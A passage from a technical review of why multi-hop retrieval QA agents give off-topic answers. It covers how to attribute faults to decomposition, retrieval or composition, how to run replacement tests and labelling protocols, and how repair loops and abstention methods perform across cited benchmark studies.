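The composer can rank the states before or after dropping all but A and B, and either order returns a rank for both. If it drops the other states first, B appears to have the oldest bridges in the country when it is really third. This answer is on-topic but wrong because the ranking covers the wrong set of states. Checking each sub-question would not reveal the error, since counting bridges, averaging their ages and ranking states are all necessary steps. Someone has to compare the combined query with the original question to catch it.

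Liao and colleagues conclude that invalid sub-questions are unlikely to be the main source of errors and that the later steps matter more. The 96.9% figure makes this sound more certain than it is. Six of the 82 questions had at least one invalid sub-question, and a similar run got 15 of the 100 questions wrong. If all six failed, invalid sub-questions could account for two-fifths of the errors. The pilot also didn't measure how many of the remaining errors came from the composer and how many from the individual queries.

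In the pilot, splitting and recombining brought no clear benefit. GPT-4o got 90% of the questions right when it wrote the query directly and 86% when the system split questions by default. With GPT-4.1 mini, splitting corrected five wrong answers, made six right ones wrong and took more than three times as long. But a database question can often be answered with one query, while a bridge question usually needs several searches, so the result supports checking the composition more than it supports giving up decomposition.

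### Composing from intermediate answers or from passages

An engineer can choose what the model is given when it composes the final answer. Zhu and colleagues tried two versions of this step in ChainRAG. In one, the model received the sub-questions and their answers but none of the retrieved text. In the other, it received all the retrieved sentences, with duplicates removed and the most relevant first, but no sub-questions or intermediate answers.

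Intermediate answers are short, and each comes from a small amount of text about one sub-question. But if one is wrong or missing, a model that is given only these answers has nothing to check it against. A model that is given the passages can recover from a bad decomposition or a misread sentence, but it has to read more text and find the connections again.

These are the token F1 scores for the three models tested:

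| Model | What the model received | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4-Plus | Intermediate answers | 51.66 | 67.35 | 55.40 |
| GLM-4-Plus | Passages | 49.40 | 70.58 | 64.22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Intermediate answers | 47.75 | 64.23 | 60.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Passages | 49.37 | 65.85 | 64.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | Intermediate answers | 50.54 | 62.55 | 60.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | Passages | 47.87 | 56.54 | 64.59 |

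All three models scored higher with passages on HotpotQA, by 4 to 9 points. On the other two datasets, neither format was consistently better, and with only 200 questions in each, differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini is better at reasoning from short answers and that the other two models are better at handling long text. This fits the averages, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini also did better with passages on HotpotQA.

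The largest difference was 8.8 points, for GLM-4-Plus on HotpotQA. Both versions retrieved evidence in the same way, so the loss probably arose later, either in the intermediate answers or in composing the final answer from them. Using only the intermediate answers, GLM-4-Plus scored lower than a basic system that searched once with the whole question (58.42). Diehl and Lim's system, which composes its answer from stored sentences in a fresh request, makes the same choice as ChainRAG's passage version.

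The two versions probably also produce different kinds of wrong answers, although Zhu and colleagues didn't label answers as off-topic. For the Beckham question, a list of intermediate answers contains only "Victoria Beckham" and "1974", so a model that copies the wrong entry gives an off-topic answer. The passages contain many other years, including David Beckham's year of birth and the year of the wedding, and a model that picks one of those gives a wrong but on-topic answer.

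A third option is to supply both. *RASER* (2026) includes a prompt that lists the intermediate facts, then the merged passages, and then the original question just before the space for the answer. Putting the question there should make the model less likely to answer the last sub-question by mistake. The prompt also calls for a concise answer and lets the model say it doesn't know, so a missing fact doesn't have to lead to an off-topic guess.

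This prompt's main weakness is its instruction to treat the intermediate facts as authoritative, because a wrong entity can easily pass the check before composition. The system discards a proposed bridge entity if fewer than 5% of the newly retrieved passages mention it, or if fewer than 5% of the retrieved passages are new. If the agent had mistaken Nicola Peltz for David Beckham's wife, a search for her would return plenty of new passages that mention her name. The prompt would then tell the model to trust the mistake, even if another passage in the same prompt named Victoria Beckham. Presenting the intermediate answers as provisional, with the passage that supports each one, would encourage the model to check them.

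## Finding the stage at which a run went wrong

After finding an off-topic answer, an engineer needs to know which stage of the agent to repair. The trace may not point to a single stage, because one run can contain several faults. Two people can read the same trace correctly and still blame different stages, so published figures for how often each stage is to blame depend partly on how the researchers chose among the faults.

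### How the published figures compare

Gao and colleagues read the full traces of 112 off-topic answers to HotpotQA questions and gave each answer one cause:

| Cause | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decomposition | 31% | 35 |
| Sub-questions: missing passage | 41% | 46 |
| Sub-questions: bad planning or reasoning | 21% | 23 |
| Composition | 7% | 8 |

The sample is small, so the margin of error for decomposition is about 9 percentage points either way, and the true share for composition could plausibly be between 4% and 13%. Gao and colleagues also give no rule for choosing between two faults in the same trace.

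Other researchers have sorted wrong answers of every kind, not only off-topic ones. *PRISM* attributes 8% of 100 manually checked failures to decomposition. Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *FAIR-RAG*, sorted 200 wrong answers from a system that lists the facts a question requires, checks the evidence against the list and searches again for whatever is missing. A language model proposed a cause for each wrong answer, and human experts checked the proposed causes. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, used GPT-4.1 and human experts to label failed runs from samples of 300 questions per test set. The test sets included BrowseComp and GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants.

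| Study | Agent | Failures counted | Where the fault lay | Rule for choosing a cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | ReAct+ on text-davinci-002 | 112 off-topic answers, HotpotQA | Sub-questions 62%, decomposition 31%, composition 7% | None stated |
| *PRISM* | GPT-4o, selecting from supplied passages | 100 failures, HotpotQA and MuSiQue | Decomposition 8% | None stated |
| Aghajani Asl and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3 8B | 200 wrong answers, 50 from each of four datasets | Retrieval 32.5%, generating the answer 31%, assessing the evidence 24.5%, decomposition 9%, other 3% | Earliest fault |
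| Zhou and colleagues | ReAct-style search agent | Failed runs, BrowseComp | Exploration about 78% | Earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable |
| Zhou and colleagues | ReAct-style search agent | Failed runs, GAIA | Exploration about 6% | Earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable |

Decomposition accounts for 31% of failures in the 2023 sample and only 8% or 9% in the newer ones, but this is weak evidence that newer agents plan better. A plan that drops the year tends to produce an off-topic answer, so bad plans should be more common among off-topic answers than among wrong answers in general. Gao and colleagues' agent gave 343 wrong answers, and decomposition caused about 35 of the off-topic ones. If decomposition caused none of the on-topic ones, it would account for about 10% of all wrong answers, close to the newer figures. The real share was probably somewhat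 higher, because some bad plans, such as one that drops "wife", lead to answers that are wrong but on-topic.

The boundaries between stages also depend on how the agent works. ReAct+ writes an intermediate answer after each search, so Gao and colleagues counted a misread passage as a sub-question fault. Aghajani Asl and colleagues' system forms its answer from all the evidence in one final step, so they counted picking the wrong person from a passage as a generation failure. They also counted answers at the wrong level of detail as generation failures, such as "1922" when the question asked for a decade. Their 31% for generation therefore covers a much wider range of errors than Gao and colleagues' 7% for composition.

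The choice of questions matters at least as much. A quarter of the 200 wrong answers came from TriviaQA, whose questions need only one fact. Retrieval caused 47% of the failures there, compared with about 28% on the three multi-hop datasets. Zhou and colleagues' figures for exploration failures differ even more between BrowseComp and GAIA, although they used the same rule for both. They define an exploration failure as following one direction before comparing the alternatives. BrowseComp questions describe their target through several clues, so an agent often has many plausible places to start. When Zhou and colleagues ran an agent five times on each question, the similarity between the runs' queries (1 means identical) fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third on BrowseComp, but stayed above 0.54 on GAIA.

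### Three rules for assigning blame

Suppose an agent answers the Beckham question like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Decomposition | Find David Beckham's wife |
| Action 1 | Search for "David Beckham wife" |
| Observation 1 | A biography of Victoria Beckham, which mentions her husband and gives her date of birth as 17 April 1974 |
| Conclusion 1 | David Beckham's wife is Victoria Beckham |
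| Composition | His wife is Victoria Beckham, so the answer is Victoria Beckham |
| Final answer | Victoria Beckham |

Under an earliest-fault rule, the cause is decomposition, because the plan has no step for finding a year. Aghajani Asl and colleagues gave their model this rule, explaining that if retrieval finds no good documents, generation will fail too, but retrieval is the root cause.

A labeller who records every fault would list at least two: the plan left out the year, and the agent composed an answer without checking it against "In which year". Some labellers would add a reading fault, because the agent ignored the date of birth in front of it. When labellers record every fault, the shares for the stages can add up to more than 100%.

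A third approach calls any wrong answer a composition failure if the retrieved text contained the right answer. The biography gives the year 1974, so this approach classes the error as a composition failure. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* used a version of this rule to get its 87.3% figure for composition failures.

Now suppose that the biography had not mentioned her date of birth:

| Rule | Biography gives the date | Biography lacks the date |
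| --- | --- | --- |
| Earliest fault | Decomposition | Decomposition |
| Every fault | Decomposition, composition and perhaps reading | Decomposition, missing evidence and composition |
| Evidence available | Composition | Missing evidence |

The agent's plan, search and answer are the same in both columns. The evidence-available rule assigns a different cause to each column only because the page contents differ.

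Zhou and colleagues' version of the earliest-fault rule also requires the labeller to decide when the error became unrecoverable, which is difficult. Here the bad plan was arguably still recoverable, since the agent could have reread the question before answering, and that would make composition the cause. Another labeller might say that this agent never rereads the question, so the bad plan was unrecoverable as soon as the agent made it.

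The earliest-fault rule is a reasonable default for deciding what to repair, but it leaves later faults unrecorded. A team that fixed every plan might find that many of the same runs then failed at composition. Recording every fault avoids this problem, though it doesn't show which fault mattered. The evidence-available rule is easy to apply because a program can search the retrieved text for the gold answer. It is more useful for choosing which traces to read than for deciding which stage caused the failure.

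### The same errors counted twice

Wan, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *π-CoT*, show how much the rule can matter. Their system translates each question into a query in Prolog, a logic programming language. The Beckham question might become:

wife("David Beckham", X), birth_year(X, Y)

A language model searches for each fact and adds what it finds to a store. Prolog then looks for values of X and Y that fit the stored facts. Finally, the model composes an answer from the passages, the stored facts and Prolog's result.

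Using Llama 3.3 70B on 500 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the system gave 253 answers that did not match the gold answer. Wan and colleagues checked each of these for a list of faults in a fixed order and assigned it to the first one that applied:

| Fault, in the order checked | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| Prolog found no stored fact for one of its steps | 91 |
| The model replaced a correct Prolog answer with a wrong one | 19 |
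| The search found no gold passage | 23 |
| The search found a gold passage, but the model did not extract the needed fact | 1 |
| The answer was right but worded differently | 43 |
| The answer was wrong for some other reason | 76 |

They then counted every fault that applied to each wrong answer, even when there was more than one. In this count, failure to extract a fact from a gold passage affected 36.4% of the wrong answers, or about 92, compared with one answer in the earlier count.

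For the other 91, a fault higher on the list applied first, and in most cases it must have been that Prolog found no stored fact. But the model extracts facts before Prolog looks for them, and Prolog can't find a fact that the model never stored, so the fixed order put a consequence ahead of its likely cause. An earliest-fault rule has to rank faults in the order they occur in the run.

The table also contains the clearest composition failures in any of these studies. In 19 cases, or 8% of the wrong answers, the model could see the correct answer, already proposed as the final answer, but gave a different one. The number was 6 out of 290 on HotpotQA and 1 out of 424 on MuSiQue. The true numbers could be higher, because the table gives no stage for the answers in its last row, which make up 30% of the total.

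Another 17% of the supposed errors were not errors. For example, the system lost credit for "Alachua County" because the gold answer was "Alachua". On HotpotQA, these mismatches made up 24% of the total. Removing them before sorting all the wrong answers keeps them from being mistaken for faults in the last stage.

### Replacing one stage at a time

A replacement test gives better evidence about causes than a coding rule, which can only describe what is in the trace. The tester replaces one stage's output with the gold version, reruns the later stages and counts the off-topic answers again. For the Beckham question, the gold decomposition includes a sub-question about the year, the gold passages include one with Victoria Beckham's date of birth, and the gold intermediate answers are "Victoria Beckham" and "1974".

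Let *O*(*S*) be the number of off-topic answers when the tester has replaced a set of stages *S*, which may be empty. The effect of also replacing stage *i* is

*E*(*i* | *S*) = *O*(*S*) − *O*(*S* ∪ {*i*})

The effect depends on what the tester has already replaced, as these invented figures show:

| Stages replaced | Off-topic answers per 100 questions (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 20 |
| Decomposition | 14 |
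| Passages | 15 |
| Decomposition and passages | 4 |

Replacing the decomposition removes 6 off-topic answers if the tester does it first, but 11 if the gold passages are already in place. Supplying the gold passages removes 5 if the tester does it first, but 10 if the decomposition has already been replaced. Replacing both stages removes 16, which is 5 more than the sum of the effects of replacing each one alone.

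The missing 5 are runs with both faults, where the plan left out the year and the search found no page that gave it. An agent given only the gold plan searches for the year, can't find it and falls back on the name. If it is given only the gold passages, they contain the year, but the agent never looks for it.

The stages' separate effects can also add up to more than their combined effect. In the trace above, either the gold decomposition or the gold intermediate answers would probably have prevented the off-topic answer, so the run would count toward both stages' effects. One solution is to use Shapley values, which average each stage's effect over every possible order of replacement and always add up to the combined effect. In the invented example, they are 8.5 for decomposition and 7.5 for passages, for a combined effect of 16. However, testing three stages this way requires eight versions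 of every run.

The test also needs a control group in which the agent reruns the same stages with nothing replaced. Agents' answers vary from run to run, so some off-topic answers will disappear on a second attempt anyway. The test should include questions that the agent answered on topic the first time as well, because a replacement can cause new off-topic answers.

A replacement test may give quite different results from reading traces. After reading traces, Gao and colleagues blamed composition for just 7% of the off-topic answers that their check had flagged, but about a quarter of those answers disappeared when the agent redid only its composition.

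*PRISM* includes a real replacement test, but it measures exact match and not off-topic answers. Giving the model the gold facts in place of the evidence that the system had selected raised exact match from 54.2% to 64.8% on HotpotQA, from 48.6% to 61.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 31.2% to 38.8% on MuSiQue. The next table compares this with what the traces alone would suggest:

| Dataset | Wrong answers where some gold evidence was missing | Net reduction in wrong answers after supplying gold evidence |
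| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 63% | 23% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67% | 25% |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 11% |

The comparison is rough because the two columns seem to be scored differently. The MuSiQue figure in the first column covers 181 wrong answers, but the exact-match score implies about 344. Even so, missing evidence was probably the only obstacle in fewer than half of the runs where some evidence was missing.

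The first column also depends on which of two descriptions in *PRISM* is right. The text describes the figures as the share of wrong answers that had complete evidence, but a table labels them as the share of questions with complete evidence that the model got wrong. The text is almost certainly right, because the MuSiQue figure, 53.59%, equals 97 of the 181 wrong answers.

Another way to test a diagnosis is to change the agent. Zhou and colleagues traced most BrowseComp failures to exploration, so they had their agent propose up to five hypotheses, investigate each one separately and compare the evidence before choosing. On a small set of BrowseComp questions, this raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points over a single ordinary run, depending on the model. The gain fits their diagnosis, but a vote among five ordinary runs gained almost as much, 7 to 10 points. The scores are consistent with a set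 of 60 questions, in which case the two methods would differ by only one or two questions per model. The accuracy results may therefore only show that several attempts are better than one, although exploring hypotheses used about a third fewer tool calls than voting.

### Separating search from synthesis

The stage at which a run went wrong is easier to find when the test controls where each fact appears. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, WebDetective, which consists of 200 questions and a modified copy of Wikipedia. One question asks who Kane Cornes's father is. The agent has to learn from Kane's page that Chad is his brother, from Chad's page that Nicole is his stepmother, and from Nicole's page that Graham Cornes is her husband. WebDetective masks each of these names everywhere except on the preceding page in the chain, so the list of pages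 an agent visited shows how far along the chain it got.

The model may already know facts that the agent did not find, so Song and colleagues asked it to fill in a blank for each one, such as the name of Kane Cornes's brother. If the agent had every fact, from its search or its memory, they counted its knowledge as sufficient, and a wrong answer then meant that it had failed to use those facts.

They tested 25 models, including these:

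| Model | Had every fact | Correct answers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 29.5 |
| Grok 4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 72.5% | 21.5% | 51.0 |
| o3-pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 15.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 24.0% | −8.0 |

When the difference is positive, it is the minimum share of questions that the model failed to answer correctly despite having every fact. The real share is higher if some correct answers came from runs without all the facts. This clearly happened with GPT-OSS-120B, which answered more questions correctly than it had complete facts for. It may have guessed some answers or memorized them in training. Song and colleagues removed questions that a Qwen3 model could answer from memory, but other models have memorized different facts.

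A model can also have a fact in memory and fail to use it in a run. Song and colleagues separated two kinds of failure among runs where the model had sufficient knowledge. For GPT-5, 18% of these runs failed because the model did not use a fact it could recall when asked directly. Another 33% failed because search results misled the model, although it could answer from clean evidence. The second kind is closer to a composition failure in an ordinary trace.

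All of these models are from 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the method is still current. Its main limitation is that it needs a specially prepared collection of pages with a single route to each answer, so it can show where an agent tends to fail but can't diagnose a run that has already taken place on the open web. Song and colleagues counted refusals separately from wrong answers, but they didn't count off-topic answers separately.

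### Finding the faulty step in a long trace

A search agent's trace can be too long for a person to check every action. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* divides traces into spans, each with one immediate goal, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. The study covers 2,790 runs from three models and two agent programs on 465 tasks.

A span counts as an error if the agent introduces, relies on or finalises a mistaken or unsupported judgement there that affects the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrects do not count. Two language models suggested error spans for each run, and two human experts then checked them against the whole trace. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on this, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per run.

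Of the successful runs, 36.9% still contained an error span. The most common error was a gap in the evidence, but runs with such gaps were less likely to fail than runs with some rarer errors, such as missed checks or settling on one candidate too soon. Counting faults is therefore a poor way to find the most harmful ones. Counts also need adjusting for how often each kind of span occurs. Retrieval spans were frequent but seldom wrong, while spans in which the agent made a decision or finalised the answer had much higher error rates.

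The researchers selected 1,000 of these runs, averaging about 12 spans each, to test whether a language model can find the error spans. They warn that a model given the whole trace may mistake harmless exploration for an error, concentrate on the final answer, or miss an early assumption that later steps depend on. Their own method, DRIFT, examines what the agent came to believe. If an agent mistook Nicola Peltz for David Beckham's wife, it would work roughly like this:

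1. One model lists the agent's claims. It records where the agent first suggested that Peltz was the wife, where it began to rely on this, and which later spans reused it.
2. Another model looks for support in the trace and labels it direct, weak, missing or conflicting. Here the article is about Brooklyn Beckham's marriage, so the claim has no support.
3. Further models check particular kinds of claim, such as those about entities, conditions in the question or calculations.
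4. A last model marks the spans that committed to the unsupported claim or built on it, including the search for Peltz's year of birth and the final answer.

DRIFT improved the detection of error spans and of the first error by up to 30 percentage points over the alternatives, which included simply prompting a model with the trace. The typical gain was smaller.

Checking claims may work less well for off-topic answers. In the trace where the plan drops the year, the agent's only factual claim is that David Beckham's wife is Victoria Beckham, which is true and well supported. An automatic judge will find the fault only if it also treats "this answers the question" as a claim to check. DRIFT's check on conditions might do this, but the study does not report off-topic answers separately.

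Narrower judgements seem easier to automate. Mo and colleagues' judge, for example, was used only to check whether passages contained a needed fact, and its judgements usually matched people's. A team could ask a model several such questions, such as whether the plan includes looking up a year and whether any passage gives one, and have a person decide the cause.

### A protocol for labelling causes

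A team that wants figures for its own agent could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down the stages and the rule before reading any traces.** A sensible choice is to record every fault and mark the earliest one as the main cause, following the order of events in the run. The instructions should include borderline examples, such as a plan that drops the year when the retrieved page happens to give it.
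2. **Collect at least 100 off-topic answers, and preferably 200.** If a stage causes 30% of them, the margin of error is about 9 points with 100 answers and 6 with 200. An agent that goes off-topic 3% of the time would have to answer about 3,300 questions to produce 100 cases. An automatic check can speed up the search, but the sample will then lack the kinds of off-topic answer that the check misses. Labelling a random selection of the answers it passed helps to correct for this.
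3. **Practise on about 20 other traces.** Two people label them, discuss their disagreements and revise the instructions. These traces should not count towards the results.
4. **Have both people label every trace independently.** Neither should see the other's labels or a language model's suggestion until they have finished.
5. **Measure agreement beyond chance.** Cohen's kappa is (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of traces on which the two people agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 traces, and each blames sub-questions for 50, decomposition for 30 and composition for 20. Chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so kappa is 0.42 / 0.62, or about 0.68. If kappa is much lower than this, the team should revise the instructions and label the traces again.
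6. **Settle the remaining disagreements with a third person, and keep the original labels.** If the two labellers' shares for a stage differ by 10 points, readers should know this before they rely on the final figure.
7. **Run a replacement test on the stage that receives the most blame.** If the gold version of that stage removes few off-topic answers compared with the control group, the team should test the other stages, alone and in combination, before spending time on a repair.

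## Catching and repairing off-topic answers

Nobody reads a live agent's trace before its answer goes out, so an automatic repair usually has to start before the failed stage is known. Gao and colleagues' method, Dr3, tries a repair for each stage in turn, from last to first. It appears to be the only repair tested specifically on off-topic answers. Researchers have tested the alternatives for accuracy or for how well they detect wrong answers of every kind.

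### A repair loop that works backwards

Suppose the agent's second search found only a page about Victoria Beckham's fashion label, and the agent answered "Victoria Beckham". Dr3 would proceed like this:

1. A language model checks whether "Victoria Beckham" is a possible answer to the question. If so, the loop ends.
2. Otherwise, the agent composes its answer again from the same trace, starting with the hint "The answer is not Victoria Beckham". The model checks the new answer, as it does after every later repair.
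3. If that answer is also off-topic, the agent goes back to its last sub-question, replaces the passage with another of the search engine's results, and works forward to a new final answer. It tries up to three replacements, then does the same for the sub-question before, and so on back to the first.
4. If no replacement helps, a language model rewrites the decomposition. The prompt casts it as a teacher correcting a student's plan, and it has to analyse the plan and give advice before writing a new one. The agent then runs the new plan.
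5. The loop ends at the first answer that passes the check, or when there is nothing left to revise.

A run with *n* sub-questions can therefore produce up to 3*n* + 2 new answers. That is 8 for two sub-questions and 23 for seven, the most the agent could ask.

The loop stops at the first on-topic answer, whether or not it is true. When the agent composes again in this example, it still doesn't have Victoria Beckham's year of birth, and the hint has ruled out her name as an answer. If the model guesses "1975", the answer passes and the loop ends before the agent tries another passage.

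### What the repairs achieved

Gao and colleagues added the repairs one at a time on HotpotQA, using text-davinci-002 as before. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Repairs in use | Flagged by the check | Off-topic by hand | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.69% (118) | 23.09% (115) | 31.0% (155) |
| Composing again | 18.07% (90) | Not reported | 32.0% (160) |
| Composing again and replacing passages | 9.83% (49) | Not reported | 33.4% (167) |
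| All three, including a new decomposition | 7.42% (37) | 10.24% (51) | 33.8% (169) |

According to the hand labels, the off-topic rate fell by more than half, or about 13 points, but exact match rose by only 2.8 points. There were 64 fewer off-topic answers but only 14 more correct ones, so roughly 50 answers became on-topic but stayed wrong. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match rose by a similar 3.2 points, but Gao and colleagues give no off-topic rates after repair for that dataset.

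Turning an off-topic answer into one that is on-topic but wrong may not be an improvement. A reader can reject "Victoria Beckham" at a glance, but "1975" looks plausible. Repaired answers were also less reliable than answers that passed the first time. The loop leaves those unchanged, and 151 of them were correct, so the other 18 of the 169 correct final answers came from the 118 that the check had flagged. At most 18 of the 81 flagged answers that eventually passed were therefore correct (22%), compared with 40% of those that passed at once. An agent should record that it has repaired an answer, so that users know to treat it with more caution.

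The check understates the off-topic rate after repairs. About 17 off-topic answers passed the first check and never entered the loop, a third of the 51 that people counted at the end. Retrying also gives the agent more chances to get an off-topic answer past the check. If the check missed 15% of off-topic answers, independently each time, an agent that produced eight in a row would have a 73% chance of getting at least one through. This second effect was probably small here, because without the 17, people counted 34 off-topic answers, about as many as the 37 that the check still flagged.

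Sampling more attempts can make answers worse when the checker is badly suited to the task. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) sampled up to 128 attempts per question and had a judge model pick the one with the best reasoning. With two judges that could assess logic but not whether the retrieved documents supported a claim, the chosen answers got worse as the number of attempts grew, and were often worse than those chosen by a simple majority vote. More attempts gave these judges more chances to pick something plausible but unsupported.

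### Why composing again helped so much

Composing the answer again cleared 28 of the 118 flags (24%), although Gao and colleagues had attributed only 7% of off-topic answers to composition. They suggest that the hint makes the model re-examine the whole trace, so it can also make up for a misread passage or a bad plan.

Two of their traces support this. In the Ozzie Newsome trace, the plan ended with a yes-or-no task and the agent answered "Yes". Once the hint ruled that out, the model gave his name without a new plan. In the other trace, the question asked for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game. The agent had found that he was from Los Angeles and answered "Los Angeles, California". On the second attempt, the model wrote that the answer should be a nationality and gave "American". It inferred this from his home city, and the check would have accepted it even if it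 were wrong.

The order of the repairs also favoured composing again. It came first, so it was credited with every answer it could fix, including those another repair would also have fixed. Rewriting the decomposition came last and was tried only on the 49 answers the other repairs had not fixed. It cleared 12 of them (also 24%). Its gain of 0.4 points in exact match is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work alone. Replacing passages cleared 41 of 90 (46%), but it had up to six attempts on a run with two sub-questions, while the other repairs had one each. A fair comparison would try each repair separately on the same 118 answers.

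The test would also need a control in which the agent composes again without the hint. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports a related test in which small models learned only that their last answer was wrong and had to answer again. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.45%, partly because ruling out one option in a multiple-choice question makes the right one easier to guess. Dr3's second attempt may therefore help more because the agent rereads the question than because it learns that its first answer was wrong.

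### Restating the question before composing

Rereading the question before answering may prevent an off-topic answer. An engineer can repeat the original question just before the agent's final answer and add the expected type of answer, as in "In which year was David Beckham's wife born? Answer with a year, or say that you did not find one." Without the last clause, the agent might guess a year.

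The closest evidence comes from *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026), which tested multimodal conversations where the question appeared in an earlier turn. Repeating the question in the final turn raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-Omni, from 81.8% to 95.2% on 1,250 open-ended tasks. It corrected 180 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. An agent at the end of a long search is in a similar position, with the question far back in its context, but these tasks were not multi-hop searches.

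Repetition also helps with short prompts, though mainly when the model answers without reasoning first. In that setting, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repeating the whole prompt clearly helped in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and clearly hurt in none. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated words. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports that repeating the question raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy by 3.09 points when the prompt demanded a direct answer, but by only 0.67 points with default prompts. The gain may be smaller there because a model that reasons at length already restates the question.

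None of these tests counted off-topic answers or measured the effect of naming the expected type. But naming it takes one line of text, so it is worth trying first.

### Checking the evidence and the question

Dr3's check does not test whether an answer is true. *ComposeRAG* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks whether the retrieved passages support each intermediate answer and the final one. If an intermediate answer fails, the system can reword the sub-question and search again. If the final answer fails, a language model reads the whole trace, identifies the likely mistake and writes instructions for a better decomposition. The system then starts again, up to three times.

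On 200 MuSiQue questions, allowing these restarts raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 37.5% to 41.5%, a gain of eight questions. Accuracy was highest when runs produced 4,000 to 5,999 tokens in total, and fell sharply beyond 6,000. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to harder questions needing more restarts, which is plausible, but the fall also means that long repairs seldom produced a correct answer.

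Like other checks on claims, a check for support can miss an off-topic answer such as "Victoria Beckham", because the passages may support everything the agent found. The check can also reject correct answers that come from the model's memory rather than the passages. Wu and colleagues looked at questions that a rival system, Search-o1, got right and ComposeRAG got wrong. About 18% of Search-o1's answers to these questions had no direct support in the passages it retrieved.

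*SG-FSM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to checking for off-topic answers. It lists losing sight of the original question as one of four common errors, though it doesn't count how often this happens. Its agent moves through a fixed series of states, in which it writes a sub-question, finds the answer in the supplied passages and decides whether to continue. After the loop ends, the model receives the original question again, along with the sub-questions, evidence and proposed answer, and checks whether the answer is correct for that question.

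This last check raised GPT-3.5's exact match by 3.6 points on MuSiQue, 8.8 on HotpotQA and 12.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without it, the agent did worse on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA than GPT-3.5 answering directly, so the check made up for losses earlier in the process. Qwen-72B gained less, between 0 and 4.2 points. When the models also had to cite their evidence, the check lowered exact match on MuSiQue by 4.3 points for Qwen-72B and 7.4 for GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to the model withdrawing correct answers because the evidence behind them was wrong.

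The SG-FSM agent also revises its output after each state, but only to fix bad formatting. One of Wang and colleagues' examples of well-formatted output is off-topic. The question is whether the Laleli Mosque and the Esma Sultan Mansion are in the same neighbourhood, and the answer is "Ortaköy neighborhood of Istanbul, Turkey" instead of yes or no. Automatic validation that only checks format can therefore miss off-topic answers.

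A more selective approach is to identify the fault first and then choose the repair. *StepGap* does this by sorting unsupported steps into types and assigning each type its own repair. However, it flagged 12 of the 13 correct answers in its sample, so using it to decide which runs need repair would select nearly all of them.

### Repairing the sub-questions in advance

*Resource-Friendly Dynamic Enhancement Chain for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Ji, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes DEC, a system designed to stop errors before they reach the final answer. DEC plans all the sub-questions first and rewrites each one before searching. Like ChainRAG, it fills in missing names from earlier answers. The rewriting prompt also includes the original question, so the model has a chance to restore a condition that the plan dropped.

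With Llama 3.1 8B, removing the rewriting lowered the share of answers that contained the gold answer from 47.2% to 36.5% on HotpotQA, and from 17.2% to 8.7% on MuSiQue. The test doesn't separate the effect of restoring conditions from the effect of adding names. With GPT-4o, DEC beat a single search on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA but not on HotpotQA, where it scored 60.3% against 62.0%. A stronger model may benefit less from rewriting on two-hop questions.

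DEC doesn't check the final answer against the original question. If the plan has no question about a year and the rewriting doesn't add one, the agent will still answer "Victoria Beckham".

### Refusing when two answers disagree

Sometimes the best repair is to give no answer, but agents are not good at judging when. Ji and colleagues tested DEC on a version of MuSiQue that includes unanswerable questions. DEC correctly classified 63.1% of questions as answerable or unanswerable, compared with 56.0% and 53.0% for two older methods. Guessing would score about 50% if the two kinds were equally common.

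Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, use disagreement between two answers as the signal. The model answers the question directly, then again with the help of a decomposition. If the two final answers differ in meaning, it outputs "I don't know". For the Beckham question, this would happen if the model answered "1974" directly and "Victoria Beckham" through the sub-questions.

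They tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. Decomposition itself did little for the accuracy of the three strongest models, but disagreement was often a good sign of error. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 answered 53.9% of questions correctly when asked directly. The published rates imply roughly the following for 1,000 such questions, when the model receives the whole decomposition at once:

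| | Answered | Refused | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer correct | 453 | 86 | 539 |
| Direct answer wrong | 185 | 276 | 461 |
| Total | 638 | 362 | 1,000 |

The refusals would raise accuracy among the answered questions from 54% to 71%, at the cost of 86 correct answers.

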